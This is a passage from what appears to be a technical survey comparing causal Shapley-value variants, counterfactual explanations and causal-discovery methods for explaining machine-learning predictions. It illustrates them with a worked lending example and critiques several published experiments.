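Researchers now mostly treat the value function as a choice that people should state, and Sarpong and Commey include it in their ten-item checklist for publishing scores. For tabular data, they recommend marginal scores by default. They suggest also discussing conditional scores when the features are structurally related, such as when one column is a function of another. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead proposes splitting the score to cover both the model and the relations between features.

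Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice between marginal and conditional expectations is "not a settled matter" and that the two kinds of score estimate different quantities. Recent versions of TreeSHAP, the SHAP software for models built from decision trees, use marginal expectations by default. Gnasso prefers conditional ones for finding which features carry information about the prediction. He says conditional scores lacked error bars, and he provides a way to calculate them. In simulations with 500 cases, his 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. The simulated features followed the pattern of dependence that his method assumes, so the intervals may be less accurate on real data.

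Janzing and colleagues' derivation of their causal interpretation needs only the fact that a model's inputs cause its output. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly write that the interpretation requires the user to specify the causal graph correctly, which would be true of a claim about the world rather than about the model.

The word "interventional" adds to the confusion because it is used in two senses. Chen and colleagues use it for marginal scores, which describe what happens when somebody changes the form, while *Rational Shapley Values* reserves it for interventions on the true features. If employers set every applicant's salary to 75,000, people's savings would change too, and the lending model's average total would be 202,500 instead of 225,000. The 202,500 happens to equal the conditional expectation here, but it wouldn't if family wealth affected both salaries and balances. To calculate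 the effect of a real change in salary, we need to know how the features cause one another, which Janzing and colleagues' argument allowed us to ignore.

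## Importance scores that use a causal graph of the features

Marginal scores leave out any effect a raise would have on the applicant's savings. Several researchers want to keep importance scores but compute them on a causal graph of the features, so that a feature also gets credit for its effects on other features. Their methods divide the credit differently and require different amounts of causal knowledge.

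### Putting causes before effects

An ordinary Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give each order π a weight *w*(π) instead:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including }i)-v(\text{features before }i)\bigr]$$

The weights add up to 1. To give credit to root causes, Frye and colleagues use only the orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. Their value function is the conditional expectation.

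In the lending example, salary affects the balance, so salary must join first. People who earn 75,000 have an average total of 202,500, which is 37,500 below the overall average of 240,000, so the applicant's salary gets a score of −37,500. Her balance is 500 below the average for people with her salary, and the model multiplies the balance by five. Her balance therefore brings the total down to 200,000 and gets a score of only −2,500.

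These scores break one of Shapley's axioms, symmetry, which gives equal scores to features that always add the same amount. Frye and colleagues think this axiom is too strict when one feature causes the other. Their method can work from a list of some causes and their effects instead of the whole graph, and with no list it returns the ordinary conditional scores.

One test of asymmetric scores used a neural network that predicts from census data whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The test placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status, in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric score, roughly 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Treating native country as a root cause is more doubtful, since family background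 may affect both where people are born and how long they stay at school.

The order can also be reversed. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions in which women mostly applied to a more competitive department. In one set, this was the only reason why 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the other, men also received more referrals, which the data didn't record, and the figures were 64% and 36%. The researchers put department before gender, so that gender's score would show only what it added once the department was known. The score was about zero for the model trained on the first set, but not for the one trained on the second. This is a useful test for discrimination, but somebody must first decide that choice of department is a fair reason for men and women to have different chances of admission.

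Frye and colleagues also checked some of their scores against a measurable result. They trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps, and calculated the scores by adding the steps in time order. The scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. When they trained separate models on only the early part of each recording, the models' accuracy closely matched the running total of the scores. The scores therefore correctly predicted how much information the early steps contained, which is different from predicting the effect of altering a step.

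### Setting a feature and letting its effects follow

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues also use the do-operator, but they apply it to the entries on the form, whereas Heskes and colleagues apply it to the true features. The causal graph has an arrow from salary to savings, so setting the applicant's salary also changes her expected savings, but setting her savings doesn't change her salary.

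If salary joins first, the scores are −37,500 for salary and −2,500 for the balance, as before. If the balance joins first, setting it leaves her expected salary at the average, so the scores are the marginal ones, −15,000 for salary and −25,000 for the balance. The causal Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

| Score | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −15,000 | −25,000 |
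| Asymmetric | −37,500 | −2,500 |
| Causal | −26,250 | −13,750 |

Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when we set a feature and the others don't respond. The indirect effect is the further change when the others do respond. Marginal scores contain only direct effects. The direct effect of salary is −15,000 whether we set salary or the balance first. Its indirect effect is −22,500 if we set salary first and zero if the balance is already fixed, so the indirect effect averages −11,250.

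A complete causal graph is seldom available, so Heskes and colleagues propose a method that requires less information. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the features in each group vary together because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The method can then estimate everything else from data. But it can't represent a pair of features where one causes the other and both also share a hidden cause, such as when salary affects savings and unmeasured family wealth affects both.

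Their main illustration is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Marginal scores explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, which reflected that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season.

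Heskes and colleagues find the causal scores the most natural, and cite psychological research on how people compare events with what is normal. They didn't test this on anyone, and they say user studies are still needed. The example shows that the scores can differ a lot in practice, but it can't show which is right.

### Two equal features and three possible graphs

Janzing and colleagues' example shows the effect of the graph most clearly when the two features are swapped, so that the model is *f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = *x₂*. The features are still always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and their scores for the input (1, 1) again add up to 1/2.

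Setting *X₂* to 1 makes the output 1 under any causal graph. If *X₁* causes *X₂*, setting *X₁* to 1 also makes the output 1, because *X₂* becomes 1 too. Whichever feature is set first then adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a causal score of 1/4. But if *X₂* causes *X₁*, or a hidden cause determines both, setting *X₁* does not change *X₂*. *X₁* then adds nothing in either order, so the causal scores are 0 for *X₁* and 1/2 for *X₂*.

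| What is true of the features | Causal scores of *X₁* and *X₂* | Asymmetric scores of *X₁* and *X₂* |
|---|---|---|
| *X₁* causes *X₂* | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |
| *X₂* causes *X₁* | 0 and 1/2 | 0 and 1/2 |
| A hidden cause determines both | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so we can't determine from them which row is correct. Marginal and conditional scores don't depend on the graph. The marginal scores are 0 and 1/2 for all three graphs, and the conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4.

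The bottom row shows a weakness of the asymmetric method. Neither feature causes the other, so the method allows both orders, and the conditional expectation gives *X₁* a score of 1/4, even though changing *X₁* on the form or in the world would have no effect on the output. Heskes and colleagues point out that the asymmetric method can't distinguish two features that share a hidden common cause from two that affect each other.

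When *X₁* does cause *X₂*, the choice between giving each feature 1/4 and giving the root cause 1/2 depends partly on taste. Heskes and colleagues say people tend to blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours the asymmetric order.

However, the asymmetric order can make scores jump for no good reason. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. For an input with output 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the analyst then adds an arrow from *X₁* to *X₂* with zero strength, the causal scores stay the same, but the asymmetric scores become 0 for *X₁* and 1/2 for *X₂*.

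### Explaining an outcome instead of a model

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, extend the idea to real outcomes. The value function of their do-Shapley values is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

If *Y* is a model's output, the scores are the same as causal Shapley values. But *Y* can also be a real-world outcome, such as whether customers stay with a video-streaming company. The company may want to know how much discounts, sales calls and software bugs contributed. It can't go back and offer the same customers different discounts, so the analyst has to work out the effects from past records and a causal graph.

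Jung and colleagues prove that only do-Shapley values meet four conditions. The scores must add up to the whole effect. A feature must get zero if it has no causal effect on the outcome, whatever other features we set. Two features with the same effects must get the same score. The sum of the scores for any group of features must approximate the effect of setting that group.

The method needs the full graph, with every hidden common cause marked. Jung and colleagues show that the records then determine the scores if two conditions hold. First, the outcome shares no hidden cause with any feature. Second, no feature is linked to one of its direct effects by a hidden common cause, or by a chain of features in which each shares a hidden cause with the next. The lending example fails the second condition if family wealth affects both salary and savings but isn't recorded.

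Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, give an example in which the observed data can't determine a feature's causal effect. A hidden variable *U* determines *X*, so *X* always equals *U* in the data. In one world *Y* is *X* − *U* plus noise, and in another *Y* is only noise. The data look the same in both worlds, because *X* − *U* is always zero. But raising *X* by 1 without changing *U* would raise *Y* by 1 in the first world and have no effect on *Y* in the second.

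Even a correct graph without hidden causes may not be enough. Suppose *Y* in the two-feature example is a real outcome and *X₁* causes *X₂*. To find the effect of setting *X₂* to 1, we need to know what happens when *X₁* is 0 and *X₂* is 1, but no such case exists. If *Y* were a model's output, we could run the model on that input.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on simulated data from three graphs, where they knew the true scores. Its rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.80 and 0.93 with the true rankings. The correlations for conditional Shapley values were −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52, so in two cases their rankings tended to reverse the true order. One version of the method stayed accurate even when one of its two statistical models was wrong. Jung and colleagues gave the method the correct graph in all of these tests.

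### Computing the scores exactly

Like other Shapley values, do-Shapley values seem to require a separate calculation for every group of features. Witter and colleagues found that many of these calculations are redundant. If *X₁* affects the outcome only through *X₃*, setting both features has the same effect as setting *X₃* alone. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) trains a structural causal model on the data and uses it to answer questions about interventions. It had already saved time by storing the repeated values. Witter and colleagues' algorithm finds all the groups with different values and calculates each value once, which gives the exact scores.

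If 20 features form a single chain that leads to the outcome, the algorithm has to calculate only 21 different values, including the one with no feature set, instead of more than a million. Across 156 real datasets, the number of different values was often well below the maximum. Once the algorithm had calculated them all, its error fell to the computer's rounding error, while standard methods still made noticeable errors after twice as many calculations.

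Witter and colleagues also made it easier to check whether the records determine the scores. If the records determine the effect of setting each feature by itself, they also determine the effect of setting any group of features, so 20 features require only 20 checks.

The algorithm saves time only when some features block the effects of others. If a model uses all of its inputs directly, no feature blocks any other, and the exact calculation takes as long as before. The algorithm will therefore be most useful for explaining real outcomes, or models that ignore most of the features in the graph.

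### Scoring the arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) score the arrows of the graph in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They object that the asymmetric method always scores a cause before its effects are known, so the cause gets no credit for interacting with them. They also think causal Shapley values give the applicant's balance credit for savings that came from her salary.

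Intervening on an arrow changes the value that one feature passes to another and leaves the feature's other arrows alone. The score of an arrow *e* is

$$\Psi(e)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f\mid do(\text{arrows up to and including }e)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f\mid do(\text{arrows before }e)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Π is the set of allowed orders, in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of the arrows out of it.

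The three arrows in the lending example score −22,500 (salary to balance), −15,000 (salary to output) and −2,500 (balance to output). Salary's total score is −37,500, the sum of its two outgoing arrows. Its asymmetric score is the same, but the two methods can differ when a model does more than add up its inputs.

Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with a feature *X₁* that is uniform between 0 and 1, and a feature *X₂* that equals *X₁* plus another uniform amount. The output is the larger of the two features. For the input (1, 2), they report edge scores of 3/2 for *X₁* and 1/2 for *X₂*, and causal scores of 3/4 and 5/4. They conclude that *X₁* deserves more credit than *X₂*.

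But these figures assume an output of 0 when nothing is set, even though the added amount is random everywhere else in the calculation. The paper's general definition requires starting from the average output, which is 1. The edge scores are then 1/2 each, and the causal scores are 1/4 for *X₁* and 3/4 for *X₂*. Equal credit seems right, because *X₁* and the added amount are both 1/2 above their averages. So the edge method does move credit from *X₂* to *X₁*, but less than the example suggests.

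In their experiments, the edge method came much closer to a benchmark than the other methods. On simulated data with a neural network, its average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal scores, 58.75 for causal scores and 78.92 for asymmetric scores. On census data, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the next best method, causal Shapley values.

This result is weak evidence that the edge scores are better. To make the benchmark, Sun and colleagues replaced each feature that had several arrows with separate copies, one for each arrow, and then scored the copies. This procedure is very close to the edge method, so the edge method was almost bound to do well.

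The edge method needs a complete causal graph, and its formulas don't allow for hidden common causes. It also has a milder version of the asymmetric method's instability. In the model that returns 1 if exactly one input is 1, adding the zero-strength arrow changes the edge scores from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3.

### When the graph is wrong

All these methods depend on causal knowledge that people rarely have. Frye and colleagues say that the full causal model behind a dataset is almost never known, since there may be hundreds or thousands of features. Algorithms can try to learn a graph from data, but their performance varies widely. Frye's and Heskes's methods need only a rough causal order, which gives the analyst fewer chances to make a mistake, but she still has to get that order right.

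Mistakes in the graph carry over into the scores. Suppose again that every extra 10,000 of salary raises savings by 3,000, but family wealth makes the effect look like 5,000. An analyst who leaves wealth out of the graph will treat the whole 5,000 as an effect of salary. Our applicant earns 15,000 less than average, so the indirect part of her causal score for salary becomes −18,750 instead of −11,250. The analyst could not detect the error from the records of salaries and balances.

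Frye and colleagues accept that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise users to have an expert check it. Witter and colleagues treated learned graphs as correct in their experiments, which was reasonable because they were testing speed and numerical accuracy. An exact do-Shapley value is exact only for the graph the analyst supplied, and they leave the effect of errors in that graph to future work.

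### Credit for a feature the model ignores

If *X₁* causes *X₂*, then *X₁* gets a causal score of 1/4 for the model that returns *x₂*, even though the model never uses *X₁*. Janzing and colleagues want to explain the algorithm, so they consider a score like this a fault. Their objection to conditional scores applies equally to causal ones.

Heskes and colleagues think the method's purpose is to credit root causes, such as genetic markers, that affect a prediction only through other features. They complain that marginal scores ignore these features, though people usually count them as causes. In a talk, Bucur (2025), who co-wrote *Causal Shapley Values*, recommended intervening on the true features when the aim is to explain the process that generated the data.

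Janzing and Blöbaum also co-wrote the do-Shapley paper, in which a feature can get credit even if it acts only through other features. This is consistent with their earlier position because do-Shapley values can explain an outcome in the world, and in that case there is no form to distinguish from the applicant. Jung and colleagues also describe how to limit the scores to direct causes, so that features that act only indirectly get zero.

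For a model's output, splitting the score into direct and indirect effects settles most of this disagreement. The score of 1/4 for *X₁* is entirely indirect. Similarly, if a lender's model uses salary but not race, and discrimination lowers some applicants' salaries, race has no direct effect but may have a large indirect one. A regulator who saw only the total might accuse the lender of using race as an input, and one who saw only the direct effect might not learn that race affects who gets a loan.

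## Counterfactuals and causal models as replacements for importance scores

Causal Shapley values still give each feature one number. Some researchers think causal questions need a different kind of answer, either a statement of what would have changed the decision or a causal model that people can use to work out the effects of changes.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the model's decision to change. The applicant in the lending example earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank. She could learn that the model would have approved her if the form had shown a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. Anyone who can run the model can check either claim by entering the new number. She can't work out from a salary score of −15,000 what a different salary would do.

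Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use two methods of finding such changes. One, which Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed, searches for the altered input *c* that minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c),\,y\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(c,x)$$

Here *x* is the actual input and *y* is the decision the person wants. The loss is small if the model gives *c* that decision, the distance is small if *c* is close to *x*, and λ sets how much closeness matters. The other method, DiCE, looks for several altered inputs at once and favours sets whose members differ from one another.

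These explanations are causal in the same sense as marginal Shapley values, because they describe the effect of changing the form. But they are incomplete. Suppose that changing the applicant's race on the form would also get her approved. If a change of race counts as larger than an extra 5,000 in the bank under the distance measure, a search for the closest change will return the bank balance and leave out race. A lender could choose the measure to hide discrimination in this way. So the applicant can't conclude that the features missing from her explanation made no difference.

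### Necessary and sufficient features

Mothilal and colleagues also use counterfactuals to test importance scores. They call a feature's value necessary to the extent that changing it, and nothing else, would change the output. They call it sufficient to the extent that the output would stay the same if we kept that value and changed everything else. For a feature *xⱼ* with the value *a*, and an output *y\**, the two measures are

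$$\alpha=P(\text{changing } x_j \text{ alone changes the output}\mid x_j=a,\ f(x)=y^*)$$

$$\beta=P\bigl(f(x)=y^*\mid do(x_j=a)\bigr)$$

A points system adapted from one of their examples shows the difference. A lender gives 40 points for a steady job, 10 for owning a home and 10 for having an old account, and it approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant with all three has 60. Without the job she would have 20, so the job is necessary. Without just the home or just the old account she would still have 50, so neither is necessary. None of the three is sufficient, because even the job by itself earns only 40 points.

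A feature with a small weight can also be necessary. Another of their models returns 1 if 0.45*x₁* + 0.1*x₂* is at least 0.5. When both inputs are 1, LIME and SHAP rank *x₁* far above *x₂* because *x₁* has the larger weight. But lowering *x₂* to 0.49 changes the output, just as lowering *x₁* to 0.88 does.

To see how often this matters, Mothilal and colleagues took 200 cases from each of three datasets about income or credit. For each case, they requested up to eight different counterfactuals from the two search methods, allowing changes to only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. They measured a feature's necessity as the share of the requested counterfactuals that the search found. To measure sufficiency, they froze the feature and let all the others vary. If the search found as many counterfactuals as it did with nothing frozen, the feature's sufficiency was zero.

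None of the top three of German-Credit's 20 features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. The other 17, changed together, had a necessity of almost 100%. The pattern was weaker on Adult-Income, and sufficiency was close to zero on both datasets. LendingClub was partly an exception because it has one dominant feature, the lender's grade for each loan. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but less often enough to produce several. Even for the top feature, sufficiency was below 20% when DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

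Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient, but their measures are very demanding. It isn't surprising that 17 features together can do more to change a decision than one can. Asking for different counterfactuals also penalises features with few possible values. The LendingClub grade has seven levels, so changing it alone gives at most six alternatives, and its necessity can't exceed 75% if the researchers request eight. A yes-or-no feature couldn't exceed 12.5%. The test of sufficiency is also much stricter than the definition. If 99% of possible changes to the other features left the decision unchanged, β would be 0.99, but a search for exceptions might still find eight and put the sufficiency at zero.

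Despite these figures, features with higher scores generally had higher necessity. The one exception was the feature that LIME ranked second on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

Mothilal and colleagues also computed importance scores from counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changed. On German-Credit, DiCE's counts gave the same top two features in 98% of cases, and LIME ranked those features 13th and 18th. The counts from Wachter's method agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with the counts from DiCE. In a hospital's model for predicting admissions from more than 200 features, DiCE gave the most importance to triage information, LIME to patients' complaints and SHAP to demographic details. So the methods can still disagree when counterfactuals replace scores.

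### Halpern's definition of an explanation

The idea of combining necessity with sufficiency comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who studies what it means for one particular event to cause another. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) object that Mothilal and colleagues changed Halpern's definition in ways that matter.

The obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw was the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern's definition lets us hold some other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is what Halpern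 calls an actual cause.

An actual cause can also be a combination of features. The applicant from the earlier example has both an unpaid debt and a past bankruptcy, and the bank would refuse her for either one alone. She would be approved only if both entries changed, so the actual cause of her refusal is the pair.

Halpern then defines an explanation as a set of facts, relative to the situations that somebody considers possible:

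- The facts guarantee the outcome in all of these situations.
- Whenever the facts and the outcome occur together, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause.
- No smaller set of the facts meets both of these conditions.
- The facts and the outcome occur together in at least one of the situations.

Few explanations work in every situation, so Halpern also allows partial explanations. These guarantee the outcome with probability at least β and are part of an actual cause with probability at least α.

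By this definition, the unpaid debt explains the refusal. It guarantees that the bank will refuse, and it is always at least part of an actual cause. Mothilal and colleagues instead require the explanation to contain an entire actual cause. If an applicant has both an unpaid debt and a bankruptcy, the debt alone is not an entire actual cause, so only the two together would count as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with an election in which one vote is enough to win, and they think the stricter rule gives the wrong answer.

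They seem right about explanation, because the debt was enough to get her refused. But a correct explanation of a decision can be bad advice about how to change it. If the bank mentions only the debt, she may pay it off, only for the bank to refuse her again because of the bankruptcy.

Chockler and Halpern also prove that if the features don't affect one another, and some input would have produced a different output, the condition about actual causes follows from the others. Whether something counts as a full explanation then depends only on sufficiency, although this isn't true of partial explanations.

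Halpern's definition can handle cases that are difficult for importance rankings, such as explaining why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan. Existing tools for explaining image classifiers rank the pixels and build an explanation from the top of the list, but a tumour could have appeared anywhere, so all the pixels are equally important. Halpern's definition would pick out pixels at the most likely tumour sites whose values rule out a tumour there. But the probabilities it uses need to be calculated from a suitable group of patients. Almost nobody in the general population has a brain tumour, so almost any single pixel would nearly guarantee the answer "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern suggest using patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. They report no experiments, and exact explanations of this kind are too hard to compute in practice.

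### Searching for sufficient conditions

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use the same two words with a different meaning for necessity. For a condition *c*, such as having an unpaid debt, and an outcome *y*, they define

$$\text{sufficiency}=P(y\mid c),\qquad \text{necessity}=P(c\mid y)$$

If a bank refuses everyone with an unpaid debt, and 60 of every 100 refused applicants have one, the debt has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.6. Necessity here measures the share of refusals the debt accounts for, not whether paying the debt would help an applicant. Both measures are probabilities over a set of cases the analyst chooses, which can be real, altered or generated from a causal model.

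Their method, LENS, tests the simplest conditions first. It keeps each condition whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold and skips any that only add requirements to one already kept. It then reports the share of outcomes that the kept conditions cover.

Watson and colleagues show that, for a model with a yes-or-no output, the Shapley value function *v(S)* is the sufficiency of *S*, meaning the probability that the output stays the same when we hold the features in *S* at their actual values. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds to the sufficiency of other sets of features. LENS reports the sets themselves, which can be more informative. One model wrongly classified the review "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough for a positive rating, and that replacing any one of them made the rating negative.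 Three separate importance scores wouldn't show that the positive rating depended on all three words together.

On credit and spam data, LENS found sets of features with higher sufficiency than SHAP's top-ranked features, at every set size. This was inevitable, because LENS selects sets for their sufficiency and SHAP doesn't. LENS also has to check every combination of features, so it works only when there are few features. For the spam experiments, the researchers reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

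### A raise changes more than the form

Recourse means giving someone a way to get a better decision. An honest applicant has to change her circumstances, not just her answers on the form, and changing one circumstance often changes others.

If the lender tells our applicant that a salary of 100,000 would have been enough, she will think she needs a raise of 25,000. But a raise of 10,000 would be enough, because her savings would grow too. Karimi and colleagues designed the example to make this point. The counterfactual explanation is correct if only the salary on the form changes, but it overstates the raise she needs by 15,000.

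The error can also go the other way. Suppose the lender says that a balance of 30,000 would be enough, so the applicant moves to a cheaper neighbourhood to save money. If the model counts the new postcode against her, it may refuse her again even though she did what the explanation suggested. Like marginal Shapley values, counterfactual explanations therefore need a causal graph of the features before they can describe the effects of real changes. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume features are independent and leave dependence between features to future work.

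Watson and colleagues show how much advice can change when it takes causal structure into account. Their example is a 23-year-old man with a skilled job, free housing and few savings, who wanted to borrow for 45 months. When they treated the features as independent, the suggested changes included getting a highly skilled job, borrowing for 30 months, or being 65 and owning a home. When they generated cases from a causal graph, the change that ranked best by their measure was to turn 24. Age comes early in the graph, so changing it changes other features too. The suggestions from the graph also included becoming a woman, which shows that a causal graph doesn't make advice practical.

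They made up the equations behind the graph for the illustration. They also set the threshold for sufficiency at zero, so the list doesn't show how reliably any of the changes would work.

### What people learn from each kind of explanation

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether counterfactual explanations help people predict a system's decisions. They gave 127 people each driver's weight, sex, units drunk, time spent drinking and whether the driver had eaten, and asked them to judge whether the driver was over the legal alcohol limit. The participants judged 40 cases and learned the system's answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group got a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A third group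 got only the answer. Everyone then judged 40 more cases without help.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (%) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Satisfaction | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that got only the answer, but not significantly better than the causal group. It was clearly more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more. So people's preference for counterfactual over causal explanations was much stronger than any advantage in what they learned.

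The "causal" explanation in this study was a single sentence naming one feature, which is closer to reporting the feature with the highest importance score than to presenting a causal model. The study therefore doesn't compare counterfactuals with causal models. The counterfactual sentence named the same feature and also gave a value that would have changed the answer. Given that extra information, its advantage of about two percentage points is small.

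### Learning a causal graph of an image classifier

Counterfactual explanations are harder to use with images, because an edit to scattered pixels can change a classifier's output without meaning anything to a person. People would rather know whether the classifier responds to the shape of a bird's wing or to its colour. But confounding becomes a problem again when an explanation uses features like these instead of pixels. Janzing and colleagues could ignore confounders because a model calculates its output only from its inputs. Wing shape isn't an input, and the analyst may have overlooked another feature that is related to both wing shape and the output.

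Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, try to learn the causal graph from data. They take images that people have labelled with meaningful features, add the classifier's output for each image, and run an algorithm called FCI on these variables. FCI first connects every pair of variables, then removes a connection whenever a statistical test finds that the two are unrelated once some of the others are known. It uses the pattern that remains to work out which way the arrows can point. The only causal knowledge the researchers supply is that the output can't cause anything in the image.

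An arrow from a feature to the output means that the feature is a cause of the output, directly or through other variables. A two-headed arrow means that the feature and the output share a hidden common cause. FCI also has a mark for cases where the feature may be a cause but the data can't rule out confounding. These interpretations assume that causal influences leave a statistical trace and never exactly cancel out.

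In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated pictures containing bars, circles and triangles, and built a classifier whose output depended only on the vertical and horizontal bars. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely. In pictures without a circle, the simulation's equations give a 55% chance of a triangle if there is a horizontal bar and 12% if there isn't. Triangles were therefore associated with the output, although the classifier ignored them. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the list of features, as a careless analyst might.

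FCI still correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and connected triangles to the output only by a two-headed arrow, which indicates a hidden common cause. It could rule out an effect of triangles because circles also made triangles more likely but were unrelated to the output. If triangles had affected the output, circles would have been associated with it too. The two-headed arrow also showed that the list was missing an important feature, the horizontal bars.

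Sani and colleagues say that existing methods would wrongly identify triangles as important. This is plausible for scores based on associations between the labels and the output, but they don't report testing it in the simulation. Someone who could run the classifier might not need FCI, since they could erase a triangle and see that the output stayed the same. Users of Google's image-labelling service tried a similar test. The service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, and when they crudely recoloured the skin, the label changed to "monocular".

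Causal discovery is more useful when an auditor has only past outputs or can't edit a feature cleanly. It could have helped the regulator who mistook salary for an input to a formula that used only the bank balance. Among people with the same balance, salary and approval were unrelated, so FCI should remove the connection between them.

Sani and colleagues also tried their method on two real classifiers. The first sorted birds into nine groups with 86.57% accuracy, and FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes of its output. The second detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 74.55% accuracy. For this classifier, FCI most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration (denser patches in the lung) as possible causes, all of which are relevant to pneumonia.

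The X-ray result is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared 120 images of pneumonia with 120 whose reports listed no findings. Each of the seven findings they studied could therefore appear only in the pneumonia images, so a link between a common finding and the output may partly reflect how they chose the images.

On the same images, LIME and SHAP highlighted parts of the bird's body or large areas of the lung. Sani and colleagues object that this can't distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, which occupy the same pixels. The objection is reasonable, but the comparison favours their method because FCI used labels from people who knew what to look for, while LIME and SHAP used only pixels. The researchers judged the results by looking at selected images, and nobody knows which features these classifiers used. The learned graph describes the classifier's general behaviour,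 but it doesn't explain the output for a particular bird or give the size of any effect.

Calculating Shapley values for the labelled features is an alternative, but it can fail if the analyst leaves out a confounder. In a mathematical example by Sani and colleagues, this omission results in a score of zero for a feature that affects the output.

### Karimi's six questions

Karimi argues that explainable AI as a whole is "causality in disguise", and that researchers should put their effort into discovering causal models. He divides the field's work into six questions:

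| About | Questions |
|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What underlying factors generate them? |
| The model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? |
| A decision | Why did the model make it? Why would it have been different for another input? |

He matches the three rows to Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. He proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, which holds almost by definition. He also offers a theorem that the true model is necessary, meaning that anyone who uses a different causal model will get at least one of the six wrong.

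The necessity theorem depends on an assumption that almost amounts to its conclusion. Karimi assumes that for any two different causal models, at least one of the six questions has different answers. If so, a wrong model must answer at least one of them incorrectly, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular question requires the true causal model of the world. Suppose an analyst believes that salary affects savings, when in fact family wealth affects both. She will be wrong about how a raise would affect the lender's decision, but right about what happens if somebody types 85,000 into the form, because the lender's formula is the same in either case.

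In the full proof, Karimi warns that hidden common causes could distort an answer about how the model turns inputs into outputs. This is a danger for someone who has only records. But anyone with the model's code already has its causal model, since the code specifies how each number depends on the others. Karimi comes close to admitting this when he describes research on the inner workings of neural networks as successful and exact causal discovery. He says people still can't follow billions of small steps, so researchers need to group them into larger variables that people understand. Doing so summarises a causal model we already have, which importance scores also attempt to do.

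Karimi denies that his theorems are circular. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, an ideal that researchers rarely reach but can keep approaching. The comparison is limited because it can be hard to know whether a new causal graph is any closer to the truth. Researchers can test a classifier on new data to see whether it is improving, but several causal graphs may fit even unlimited observational data equally well, as Karimi acknowledges.

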